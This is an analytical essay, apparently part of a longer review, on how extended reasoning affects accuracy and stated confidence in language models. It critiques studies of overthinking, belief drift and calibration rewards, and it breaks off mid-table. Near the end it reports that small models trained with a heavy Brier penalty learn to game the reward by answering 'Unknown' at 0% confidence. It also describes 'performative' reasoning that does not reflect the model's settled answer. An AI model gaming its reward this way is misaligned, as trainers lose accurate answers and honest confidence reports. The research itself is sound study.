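Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, first let models reason normally. They then cut each chain of thought after every line, added a sentence saying that the model had suddenly got the answer, and recorded what it answered. They also tested the models with no reasoning. They counted a case as harmful overthinking if the answer was right at some point but wrong at the end. If it was still right at the end, they classed any reasoning after the first right answer as merely verbose.

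They tested five models on questions with images. The table gives the share of all questions with harmful overthinking on three of the six question sets.

| Model | AI2D (diagrams) | MathVista (mathematics with images) | MMStar (general image questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| MM-Eureka | 5.0% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.1% | 11.9% | 13.7% |
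| R1-VL | 7.8% | 14.2% | 12.3% |

The rate reached 23.3% for R1-VL on MathVision, a harder set of mathematics questions. Two other models had high rates on text-only questions too.

| Model and questions | Right with no reasoning | Right after full reasoning | Right at some point | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Intern-S1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
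| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| Intern-S1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

(The AIME accuracies are impossible with one attempt at each of its 30 problems, so they must cover a subset or several attempts.)

The last column is the difference between the two before it, so the large "gain" from stopping at the right moment is the same quantity as the harmful overthinking rate. Despite this harm, full reasoning did much better than no reasoning in all four rows.

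When a model had the right answer to an image question at some point, it still ended up wrong on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form questions. Caldarella and colleagues had another language model classify 4,842 of the failures, and it attributed far more of them to misread images and faulty logic than to arithmetic mistakes. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though herring would increase according to its explanation.

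### The problem of hindsight

Finding the first point where the model gave the right answer requires knowing that answer, which neither the model nor a user does. Caldarella and colleagues say that nobody could use their best stopping point in practice. They also tried stopping once the answer had stayed the same for several lines, which requires no answer key. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% with a wait of five lines, and to 63.2% with a wait of two.

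(They also report that the five-line rule raised harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. Added to the accuracy, that would mean that 82.7% of the shortened chains were right at some point, but only 76.6% of the full ones were. A shortened chain can't contain right answers that the full one lacks.)

Some early hits must also be guesses. If a model picked one of four options at random at $k$ separate points, the chance that it would be right at least once is

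$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k,$$

which is already 94% for ten points. Qwen3 wrote an average of about 125 lines per GPQA question. Its answers at neighboring lines were surely not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but a model that is wavering between options will often pass through the right one without having a good reason for it.

Caldarella and colleagues argue against guessing as the explanation because it should matter more on multiple-choice questions, and harm was more common on free-form ones. This is a fair argument against purely random guessing, but the two formats used different questions. A model can also mention the right number on a free-form question as one of several candidates, and counting that as a solved problem overstates the model's success.

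Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, define the stopping decision more precisely, by comparing how likely the current answer is to be right with how likely the model's eventual answer is to be right. Suppose two chains of thought each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. If the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second, the model should stop the first and continue the second.

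One experiment measured how often a model loses a correct answer when it keeps reasoning. The study's main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had to give an answer every 512 tokens while working on MATH-500 problems. The researchers took the first correct answer from each of 379 chains, regardless of how the chain ended, and had the model continue four times from that point. Accuracy fell from 100% at those points to 96.4% across the continuations. All four continuations kept the correct answer in 348 of the 379 cases, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

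This loss covers only answers that were already right, so it leaves out the wrong ones that more reasoning would correct. Using the answer key to stop every chain of reasoning at its best point raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a larger one. None of the practical stopping rules tested both improved accuracy and saved tokens.

Harder problems probably explain part of the other study's gains of 20 to 33 points on text-only questions, but only 3.8% of chains lost an early right answer on a set of olympiad problems where final accuracy was 48.8%. The frequency of checking probably matters too. With the usual limit of 4,096 tokens, Zhou, Rong and Lin checked a chain at most eight times, while Caldarella and colleagues checked after every line and so had many more chances to record a passing guess. The two studies also used different models.

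The fresh attempts also help explain why accuracy often seems to fall as chains get longer. In the small model, accuracy among chains still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points over that stretch, but the chains that finished were mostly right, and losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points. The same thing happened in every combination of model and setting where accuracy fell. This explanation applies directly to comparisons of answers by natural length, but not to experiments that force every chain to continue.

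In one test, they took 90 chains that had the right answer and inserted a false correction, which said that the model had made an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. The model was right only 32.2% of the time if it had to answer at once, but 93.6% of the time if it could continue reasoning, almost as often as without the false correction. More reasoning helped here because the model could rework the problem and find that the correction was wrong, which it often couldn't do with a misleading news report about a future event.

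The content of a model's extra reasoning may matter more than its length. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), a small model's wrong attempts at AIME problems contained more repeated calculation and self-contradiction than correct attempts of similar length.

### Commonsense puzzles

Reasoning might seem most likely to do harm on puzzles that people answer in seconds. Tang (2026) wrote 100 such puzzles, in 20 categories, for *BrainBench*. In one, someone who needs a boat repaired must choose whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 meters along the shore. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be there.

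Extended thinking raised accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The changes varied widely by category.

| Category | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what a speaker really wants | +26.7 points | +33.3 points |
| Answer already stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| Scope of a key word, such as "exactly" | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Negations and exceptions | −13.3 | 0 |
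| Everyday physics | −26.7 | 0 |

Tang calls this an "overthinking paradox" and suggests that reasoning sometimes leads models to abandon a correct first intuition, but there are too few answers to show that. The paper reports running each question ten times, yet its totals give 300 answers per model, or three per question. Each category has five questions, or 15 answers, so a drop of 26.7 points is four answers. A single question that went from always right to always wrong would lower the score by 20 points. The two models also moved in opposite directions on word scope. The gains in the first two rows are more believable because both models improved, but even the overall improvements are only ten answers for GPT-5.4 and nine for Claude.

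### Small errors over many steps

Long reasoning can also fail without the model ever changing its mind. If each step has a 2% chance of error and one error ruins the result, a chain of 30 steps succeeds 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of the time. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the risk per step also grows as the chain gets longer, because the model has more trouble attending to the information it needs. They write the error rate at step $d$ as $\epsilon_0 + \gamma' d$, which limits the chance of a chain with no errors to about

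$$\exp\left(-\epsilon_0 d - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma' d^2\right).$$

In their main test, a model has to rearrange a list by swapping neighboring items. For GPT-4o, they estimate $\epsilon_0 = 0.02$ and $\gamma' = 0.001$, and with these values their formula gives an accuracy of 35% at 30 swaps. The model scored 34%, but they had fitted the formula to the same results. They call the point where accuracy drops below 50% the deterministic horizon, and it fell between 19 and 31 swaps for all 12 models.

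Guo and colleagues say that extended reasoning causes these failures, but their experiment varied the length of the problem, not how long the model reasoned about a given problem. When they did encourage longer reasoning, accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. Letting the models call a solver helped far more. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, accuracy was 76–94% with the solver and 17–42% without it.

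The horizon is also not a general limit on reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were run only at medium effort, and their horizons are described as lower bounds. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a different task. The models looked up one word after another in a dictionary that gave each word a number, and kept a running total. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps in a single response. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Adding numbers is simpler than tracking a list of 16 items, but here the long chain of thought made the task possible.

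On such tasks, a small improvement in reliability lets a model complete many more steps. If the error rate is constant and the model never corrects itself, it has a 50% chance of successfully completing $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps, where $p$ is its accuracy per step. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

Sinha and colleagues also planted errors in the record of a model's previous answers and found that ordinary models then made more mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not. This is encouraging for calculations inside a forecast, such as working out a base rate. It is less informative about weighing conflicting evidence, and Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude probabilistic reasoning from their claims.

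### The strongest current models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so we don't know how often those models abandon a right answer. The clearest measurements come from small open models, which are far weaker. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so errors in long reasoning don't prevent the best systems from completing very long arguments. But a computer can check a formal proof step by step and reject a faulty one, while no one can check a forecast that way before the event.

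## Why confidence can grow when accuracy does not

Few of the experiments show a model becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. The clearest case is SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, where deeper reasoning barely raised the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini but clearly worsened their calibration. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated climate findings as more certain after a few hundred tokens of reasoning, but it was rating scientists' confidence, not its own. The Eternis forecaster stated about the same confidence with and without reasoning. Some models got worse in the grades and mathematics tests, but nobody asked them how confident they were.

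Four explanations come up repeatedly in this research. They overlap, and several could apply to the same response, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What longer reasoning does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | Elaborates on whatever answer the first lines favor | Answers rarely change, and confidence rises on right and wrong ones alike |
| Narrative building | Produces a coherent story that raises confidence as if it were evidence | One-sided reasoning raises confidence, and considering alternatives lowers it |
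| Distraction | Finds a use for every detail in the prompt | The harm disappears when the irrelevant details do |
| Sharpening | Narrows a spread of candidate answers to one | A single attempt looks certain even when repeated attempts disagree |

### Early commitment and the lock-in model

A model's own text influences what it writes next, so a chain of thought that favors one answer early is likely to keep supporting it. Each later line has more support to build on, and by the time the model states its confidence, it is working from a long argument for its first guess.

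Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn this idea into a formal theory called hypothesis lock-in. The language model draws a first guess $h_0$ and then generates every later token conditional on it. After $t$ tokens, the consistency of the chain is the share of tokens that support the guess:

$$\mathcal{C}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[\text{token } i \text{ supports } h_0].$$

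They assume that each supporting token makes further support more likely, so this share tends to grow, and that stated confidence grows with it. They also assume that reasoning never revises the first guess, $h_0$, so that guess alone determines whether the answer is right. Under these assumptions, more reasoning can raise confidence but not accuracy.

Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models do sometimes revise their first guess. But they need revision for their main prediction too, which is that calibration error first falls and then rises as the thinking budget $B$ grows. Suppose accuracy is fixed at $A$ and the model states the same confidence $C(B)$ for every answer. Then

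$$\mathrm{ECE}(B) = |C(B) - A|.$$

As confidence rises without a gain in accuracy, calibration error falls only while the model is underconfident. If the model starts out overconfident, its calibration should get steadily worse. Hiremath and Hiremath attribute the early improvement to reasoning that corrects surface errors, but the theory rules out such corrections.

### What the lock-in data show

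The experiment used 47 trick questions to test the theory, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-meter wall if it climbs 3 meters each day and slides back 2 each night. The answer is 8, because on the eighth day the frog reaches the top before it can slide back. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered under four instructions: answer directly, reason for two or three sentences, work step by step, or explore several approaches and check the work. A larger model was tested only without reasoning, so all the evidence about reasoning length comes from the small one.

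The average confidence in the table is the sum of the published accuracy and overconfidence gap.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

Hiremath and Hiremath predicted that ECE would fall and then rise as reasoning increased. Their published ECE instead rises and then falls, and is lowest with the most reasoning. They concede the mismatch but still call the result partial support because ECE doesn't fall steadily.

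The ECE figures also can't be right if they describe the same answers as the gaps. ECE can't be smaller than the overconfidence gap, so with heavy reasoning it must be at least 0.245, not 0.015. Averaging over three runs doesn't remove the contradiction, because the rule holds in each run and therefore in the average.

If the accuracies and gaps are correct, the experiment contradicts the paper's title. The model was almost certain of its answers before it did any reasoning. Going from no reasoning to heavy reasoning raised its confidence by 3 points and its accuracy by 28, which halved its overconfidence. Only the step from light to medium reasoning fits the theory. Confidence rose slightly and accuracy fell by 8 points, but a drop of that size on 47 questions could easily be chance.

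Even this reading is uncertain, for two reasons. Hiremath and Hiremath could score only 574 of 1,368 replies, often because the others lacked a readable answer or stated confidence. If low-confidence replies were more likely to be unreadable, the scored replies overstate the model's confidence. The instruction for heavy reasoning also told the model to try several approaches, so it changed the kind of reasoning as well as the amount.

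### Better evidence of commitment

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) shows that seeing their own first answer makes models less likely to change it. In the experiment, models chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then had a chance to reconsider. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The questions were the same, so the visible answer must have caused the difference.

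Gemma gave its answers without a chain of thought, although Kumaran and colleagues report a similar bias in o1-preview, an early reasoning model. They also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer. A model may therefore stick to a visible answer until an objection appears in the text, and then abandon it too readily. That would fit the mathematics tests, where models often abandoned correct answers as they reasoned, which strict lock-in can't explain.

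In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the model's internal activity. On 215 of 522 questions from the MMLU exam collection, the probe gave that answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the reasoning. One of these questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

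This is strong evidence that models often settle on an answer early, but it doesn't explain growing confidence. The probe's confidence was high from the beginning, so it had little room to rise during the later text. The Eternis forecaster showed much the same pattern.

R1 didn't always settle on an answer early. On the harder science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the probe and R1's forced answers both improved only gradually. On an MMLU question about Python, R1 first reasoned toward the answer for an older version. It then corrected for the newer version specified in the question, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Backtracking and similar turns made up 2.0% of reasoning steps on the MMLU questions where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, compared with 4.5% on the other MMLU questions. These turns therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, although they didn't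 reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

Other research links wrong answers to switching too often between lines of thought. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which wrong answers to hard problems used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches. Those figures imply about 60% more switches per token, whereas a model that had locked in its first guess should switch less.

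### Do forecasts drift toward the first belief?

Early commitment should also show up as a predictable drift. If a forecaster knew that more thought would raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. A rational forecaster's next change of mind is therefore unpredictable from its current belief, which statisticians call the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured departures from it by fitting

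$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{earlier}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{earlier}} + \text{error},$$

where $b$ is the probability expressed at a point in the reasoning. A positive $M$ means that high and low estimates move further apart.

They tested six models, including DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates about values, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. With chain-of-thought reasoning, $M$ was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting, so two estimates that started 60 points apart would move another 2.2 points apart at each step. A third of the combinations used a prompt that told the model to stick to its initial belief. Excluding those combinations, the forecasting average is about 0.025, or 1.5 points per step.

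This is the most direct evidence that reasoning pushes forecasts further in the direction they already lean. It doesn't show that this drift is a mistake, because moving forecasts toward 0 or 100% improves them when a model's first estimates are too cautious. He and colleagues found worse Brier scores in setups with a stronger drift, and they conclude that the drift harms accuracy. But the setups also differed in model, prompt and reasoning method, and even after the researchers controlled for these differences, the relationship remained a correlation.

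The estimates of $M$ also depend on GPT-4o, which estimated the probability expressed in the reasoning. If a model leaned toward "yes" throughout but its reasoning showed this only gradually, its belief would appear to drift. Random errors in GPT-4o's estimates would have the opposite effect, because when it overestimated a belief at one step, the belief would usually appear to fall at the next.

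When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question from opposite sides, the drift disappeared. $M$ was negative in 12 of 18 setups, and none of the values differed significantly from zero. This suggests that generating more text doesn't inevitably cause drift.

Commitment to a belief can also affect what evidence a model collects. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model that coordinates other tools formed a belief about part of a problem while reasoning, then wrote a search query to confirm it. With thinking off, the same model wrote a neutral query and found the answer. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often this happens.

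### Narrative building in people

In narrative building, the model writes an account in which each sentence follows plausibly from the last and the answer follows from the whole. This can happen even if the model favored no answer at the start. When the model then states its confidence, its context contains a coherent case for the answer and few signs of doubt, so the answer looks better supported even if the account contains no new facts.

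The idea comes from research on people. The best-known study is Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965). According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, the participants were 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates. They read a case study of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran, in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and rated their confidence. Between the first part and the last, average accuracy rose from 26% to 28% and average confidence from 33% to 53%.

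Oskamp gave people more material, so the closest equivalent for a model is adding documents to the prompt rather than raising the thinking budget, which gives the model more time to think about the same material.

In his 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Derek Koehler concluded that people become more confident in a hypothesis after any task that makes them temporarily treat it as true, such as explaining why it might be true. During the task, they see the problem and the evidence in light of the hypothesis. Considering an alternative hypothesis can weaken the effect.

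*Thinking Too Much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) examined the quality of people's judgments, not their confidence. College students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who didn't analyze their reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with expert rankings. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating the jams. Wilson and Schooler argue that people asked for reasons pick ones that are plausible and easy to put into words, then change their opinions to match.

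### Testing the comparison with people

Researchers often cite such studies when they discuss language models, but few test whether the comparison holds. Hiremath and Hiremath compare lock-in to people's habit of justifying a judgment after making it, but they don't test the similarity. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about such comparisons. R1 wrote longer chains of thought for sentences that people find hard to process, which looks like human difficulty. But it also wrote about 1,000 tokens, and sometimes around 3,000, for simple control sentences.

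*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models with and without a chain of thought on versions of six tasks that people do worse when they think in words. The models are now old, and most of them reasoned only because they were prompted to.

| Task | Effect of thinking in words on people | Effect of a chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing strings made by a hidden grammar | Worse | Worse in most models (GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4%) |
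| Recognizing a face | Worse | Worse in all six models, though one drop could be chance |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Slower | Slower in all three models (GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes instead of 2.9) |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | Worse | Mixed, with large gains for GPT-4o |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | Worse | No clear change |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | Worse | Mostly better |

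(The largest drop they report, 36.3 points on the grammar task, compares o1-preview with GPT-4o, so it isn't purely an effect of reasoning.)

The comparison held for three of the six tasks. A chain of thought usually helped on the apartment task, which is the most like an everyday judgment because it involves weighing many good and bad features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 50% to 62% on the hardest choices. Liu and colleagues suggest that deliberation hurts people on this task because they can't remember all the features, whereas a model can look back at them.

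The task with exceptions comes closest to narrative building. The models had to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, while the license plate identified each vehicle uniquely. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o usually got all ten right by the second or third pass. With one, it got about eight right even after 15 passes, the score it would get by following the 80% rule, although the correct answers were already in its prompt. When the researchers explicitly told it to match license plates, it performed as well as it had without reasoning, so it could use the answers but had favored a general rule.

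Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and speed of learning, not confidence, so their results support only the half of the narrative explanation that concerns accuracy. A follow-up, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), tested whether the findings on hidden grammars carry over to tests of implicit social bias, and found important limits to that explanation.

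### Does the story itself raise confidence?

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven ordinary models answer more than 15,000 MMLU questions, once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning. They measured confidence as the probability that each model gave to the letter it chose. Reasoning raised this probability in all seven models, and by more for wrong answers than for right ones.

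That difference could arise because the models got different questions wrong with and without reasoning. Fu and colleagues therefore also looked only at questions where a model chose the same letter both times. Accuracy on these questions can't have changed, but ECE rose in every model, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o, so confidence must have risen. On the full set of questions, the two OpenAI models were better calibrated with reasoning, because it also corrected some of their mistakes.

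Fu and colleagues suggest that a convincing argument makes its conclusion more probable as the next token. They compare this, only as an analogy, to people who become more confident by explaining. But in two of their examples, a more convincing argument didn't produce more unjustified confidence. In the first, a model had to say which of four signs is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It described all four as symptoms, then correctly chose a slow heartbeat. Its confidence was about 10 points higher than without reasoning, which doesn't fit their explanation because the reasoning didn't support the choice. In the second, a coherent but wrong argument led to a confidence of 94%, compared with over 99% for typical correct reasoning.

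Narrative building can explain growing confidence only if the meaning of the reasoning matters at least sometimes, and it's unclear how much it does. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes experiments in which a model performed just as well on particular tasks when its correct reasoning was replaced with irrelevant text or rows of dots. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck disputes the skeptical view and says the company's models reason as a human would.

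There is good evidence that the content of the reasoning affects stated confidence, at least. When Yoon and colleagues left only the supporting steps in a model's chain of thought, calibration became much worse. This is close to what Koehler found in people, and it is the strongest support for narrative building. But long reasoning doesn't necessarily harm calibration, since the unedited chains, which included alternatives, improved it.

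The format of a question can encourage one-sided reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about what people know, believe or want. The models often started from the options and looked for a way to justify one. Telling them to reach an answer before matching it to the options made them less likely to choose misleading ones. But long reasoning also failed when the models searched aimlessly or made harmful self-corrections, so one-sided reasoning was only part of the problem.

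### Distraction

Prompts usually contain only relevant information, so it makes sense for a model to try to use all of it. With more reasoning, a model can return to details it would otherwise have passed over and work them into its answer. This should lower accuracy when the details are irrelevant, but it should raise confidence only if the model also treats them as support for that answer.

The counting questions fit this account well. In one, Claude Opus 4 used an irrelevant 13% to reach an answer of 26. The grades task fits too, because the same model's predictions came to correlate more strongly with sleep, and a few real examples usually fixed the problem, presumably by showing which details matter.

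But misleading details can sway models even without reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much more a source influenced a model when it included plausible but worthless detail about its methods. The researchers tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off. On their scale of influence, the detail added 0.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking and 0.48 without, and 0.33 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking and 0.35 without. Thinking made little difference for either model.

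The exception was Qwen3, where the effect of the detail grew from 0.11 to 0.24. Thinking made that model more skeptical of sources that gave little detail, but not of those that gave impressive detail.

Distraction can't explain the SimpleQA results, because the questions are short and contain almost nothing that could distract a model. For the same reason, it can't explain the climate test results when a model sees one sentence at a time.

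### Sharpening

Before it reasons, a model may spread its probability over several answers. Reasoning tends to concentrate it on one. Suppose the candidates are A, B and C, and that reasoning has the effect of cubing their probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100%. (The cube is only for illustration.)

| Candidate | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 78% |
| B | 30% | 17% |
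| C | 20% | 5% |

The model answers A either way, so its accuracy doesn't change. If A is right, the Brier score for its confidence in A improves from 0.25 to 0.05. If A is wrong, the score worsens from 0.25 to 0.61. Over many such questions, sharpening improves the average score only if the leading answer is right more than 64% of the time, the midpoint between the original 50% confidence and the sharpened 78%. If it's right 80% of the time, the average score improves from 0.25 to 0.16. If it's right half the time, as the original confidence implied, the average worsens to 0.33.

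Sharpening therefore helps when a model starts out too cautious and hurts when its initial probabilities were about right. This could explain why reasoning improves calibration on questions the model can work out but not on obscure facts, even if it sharpens the probabilities in the same way on both.

It can also make a single attempt misleading. Suppose a model answers the question above ten times, reaching A five times, B three times and C twice, and is 90% sure of its conclusion each time. Each attempt looks nearly certain, but together they show that the model has no settled answer. Writing $r$ for a chain of thought, the average over attempts obeys

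$$\operatorname{average}_r\Bigl[\max_a P(a \mid r)\Bigr] \;\ge\; \max_a \operatorname{average}_r\bigl[P(a \mid r)\bigr].$$

The average confidence of single attempts can't be lower than the highest probability in the pooled result. In the example, the average confidence is 90%, while the highest pooled probability is at most 50%, even if the attempts that reached B and C gave all their remaining probability to A.

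Fu and colleagues' results look like an example of this effect. Once a chain of thought has argued for option C, the probability of writing "C" mostly measures how clearly the text points to C, not how likely C is to be right. The image tests in *The Cost of Reasoning* also fit, because reasoning usually made the models' token probabilities less well calibrated but improved calibration when confidence was measured by agreement across repeated attempts.

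Repeated attempts aren't a complete safeguard, since Althoubi found that a model's wrong answers were more alike with thinking on. If every attempt makes the same mistake, the pooled result will look certain too. Sharper probabilities don't always raise stated confidence, as the Eternis forecaster shows.

### When longer reasoning makes a model less sure

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* provides the best evidence that longer reasoning can weaken a model's commitment to an answer. In its test, MuSoBench, a model has to list every solution to a problem, such as all the course timetables without conflicts or all the subsets of some numbers that add up to a target. The model then says how confident it is in its list, and the researchers compare this with the share of solutions it found.

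When models reasoned briefly, they found few solutions but were still confident. Longer chains of thought went with more solutions and lower confidence. The researchers found the same pattern when they stopped chains after different numbers of reflection rounds and asked for the answer at that point. This makes it less likely that the correlation arose only because models write more about problems with many solutions, where they also have more reason for doubt.

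Only one of the three comparisons between short and long reasoning used the same model for both, Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. Even with thinking on, the model found only 10% of the valid timetables, with a calibration error of 0.77. Pooling the solutions from 32 attempts raised the share to 50% and lowered the error to 0.64.

The researchers attribute the overconfidence to cognitive rigidity, meaning that a model settles too early on a few lines of thought. They measured how widely Qwen3-8B spread its attention over earlier tokens. With long reasoning, the spread was wider in the middle layers but narrower in the deepest ones. They interpret both differences as support for their explanation, but this evidence is weak because attending to many tokens isn't the same as considering many answers.

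Confidence may fall on this task for a simpler reason, which is that each new solution proves the earlier list was incomplete and so gives the model evidence that it was too sure. Going over the same vague memory again on SimpleQA provides no such evidence.

### Which explanation fits which case

Narrative building and sharpening fit the SimpleQA results best. When *gpt-oss-20b* reasoned longer in Zhao and colleagues' test, almost all of its new wrong answers were to questions it had declined when it reasoned less. Early commitment doesn't explain this well, because the model hadn't previously committed to any answer on those questions. A longer search may have produced a candidate answer and enough plausible text around it that the model answered instead of declining.

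None of the four explanations fits the climate results well. Early commitment predicts that overconfidence keeps growing with the thinking budget, but it peaked at a budget of 384 tokens, far below the maximum of 24,576. Sharpening could make Gemini more certain of the label it chooses, but doesn't explain why its choices would shift toward "very high". Narrative building might explain that shift if Gemini wrote mainly about why a finding could be true. The researchers could check this by reading its reasoning at each budget.

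Distraction is the obvious explanation for the results on the grades and counting tasks, although the grade errors also depended on how far the predictions were from the average. The mathematics results are the strongest evidence against early commitment, since a model that goes from a correct answer to a wrong one must have revised its answer.

The forecaster is the most informative exception. It usually settled on an answer before it reasoned, and reasoning then concentrated its probabilities further, so it seems to have shown both early commitment and sharpening. Yet its stated confidence didn't rise, possibly because its developer had trained it with a score that depends on the probability it states.

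## How training rewards shape stated confidence

Verifiable-reward training gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, whether the model states 60% confidence or 100%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule and predicts that models trained with it will be overconfident. If that prediction is right, part of the overconfidence blamed on long reasoning comes from this training.

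A reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence creates no incentive to raise it, but also doesn't stop it from rising for other reasons. Such a reward does affect the probability a model gives to its answer tokens. A model gets more reward if it produces a correct answer every time instead of 70% of the time, so training pushes that probability toward 100%.

### A reward that depends on confidence

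Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence and subtract a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. With stated confidence $p$ and outcome $y$ (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), the reward is

$$R = y - (p - y)^2.$$

If the answer's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected penalty is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, so the expected reward is

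$$q - (p-q)^2 - q(1-q) = q^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence $p$ and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the answer has a true chance $q$ of being correct, the expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest when $p = q$. For example, when $q$ is 0.6, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.20. A model that states the true chance earns $q^2$ on average, which grows with $q$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

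If the penalty is weighted too heavily, a model can get a higher reward for an answer that is certain to be wrong than for one that might be right. When the penalty is multiplied by $k$, a model that accurately states its probability $q$ of being right gets an average reward of $q - k\,q(1-q)$. With $k = 2$ and a 30% chance of being right, that is −0.12. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, gets 0.

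Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that small models do learn this trick. On the hardest questions in one reading test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 21.0% right when trained on correctness alone, 20.3% with $k = 1$ and 9.6% with $k = 2$. On one set of mathematics problems, $k = 2$ brought accuracy to almost zero. Training with the Brier penalty and no correctness reward did the same on every set they tried. Some of these models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

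### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets, including SimpleQA, GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
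|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
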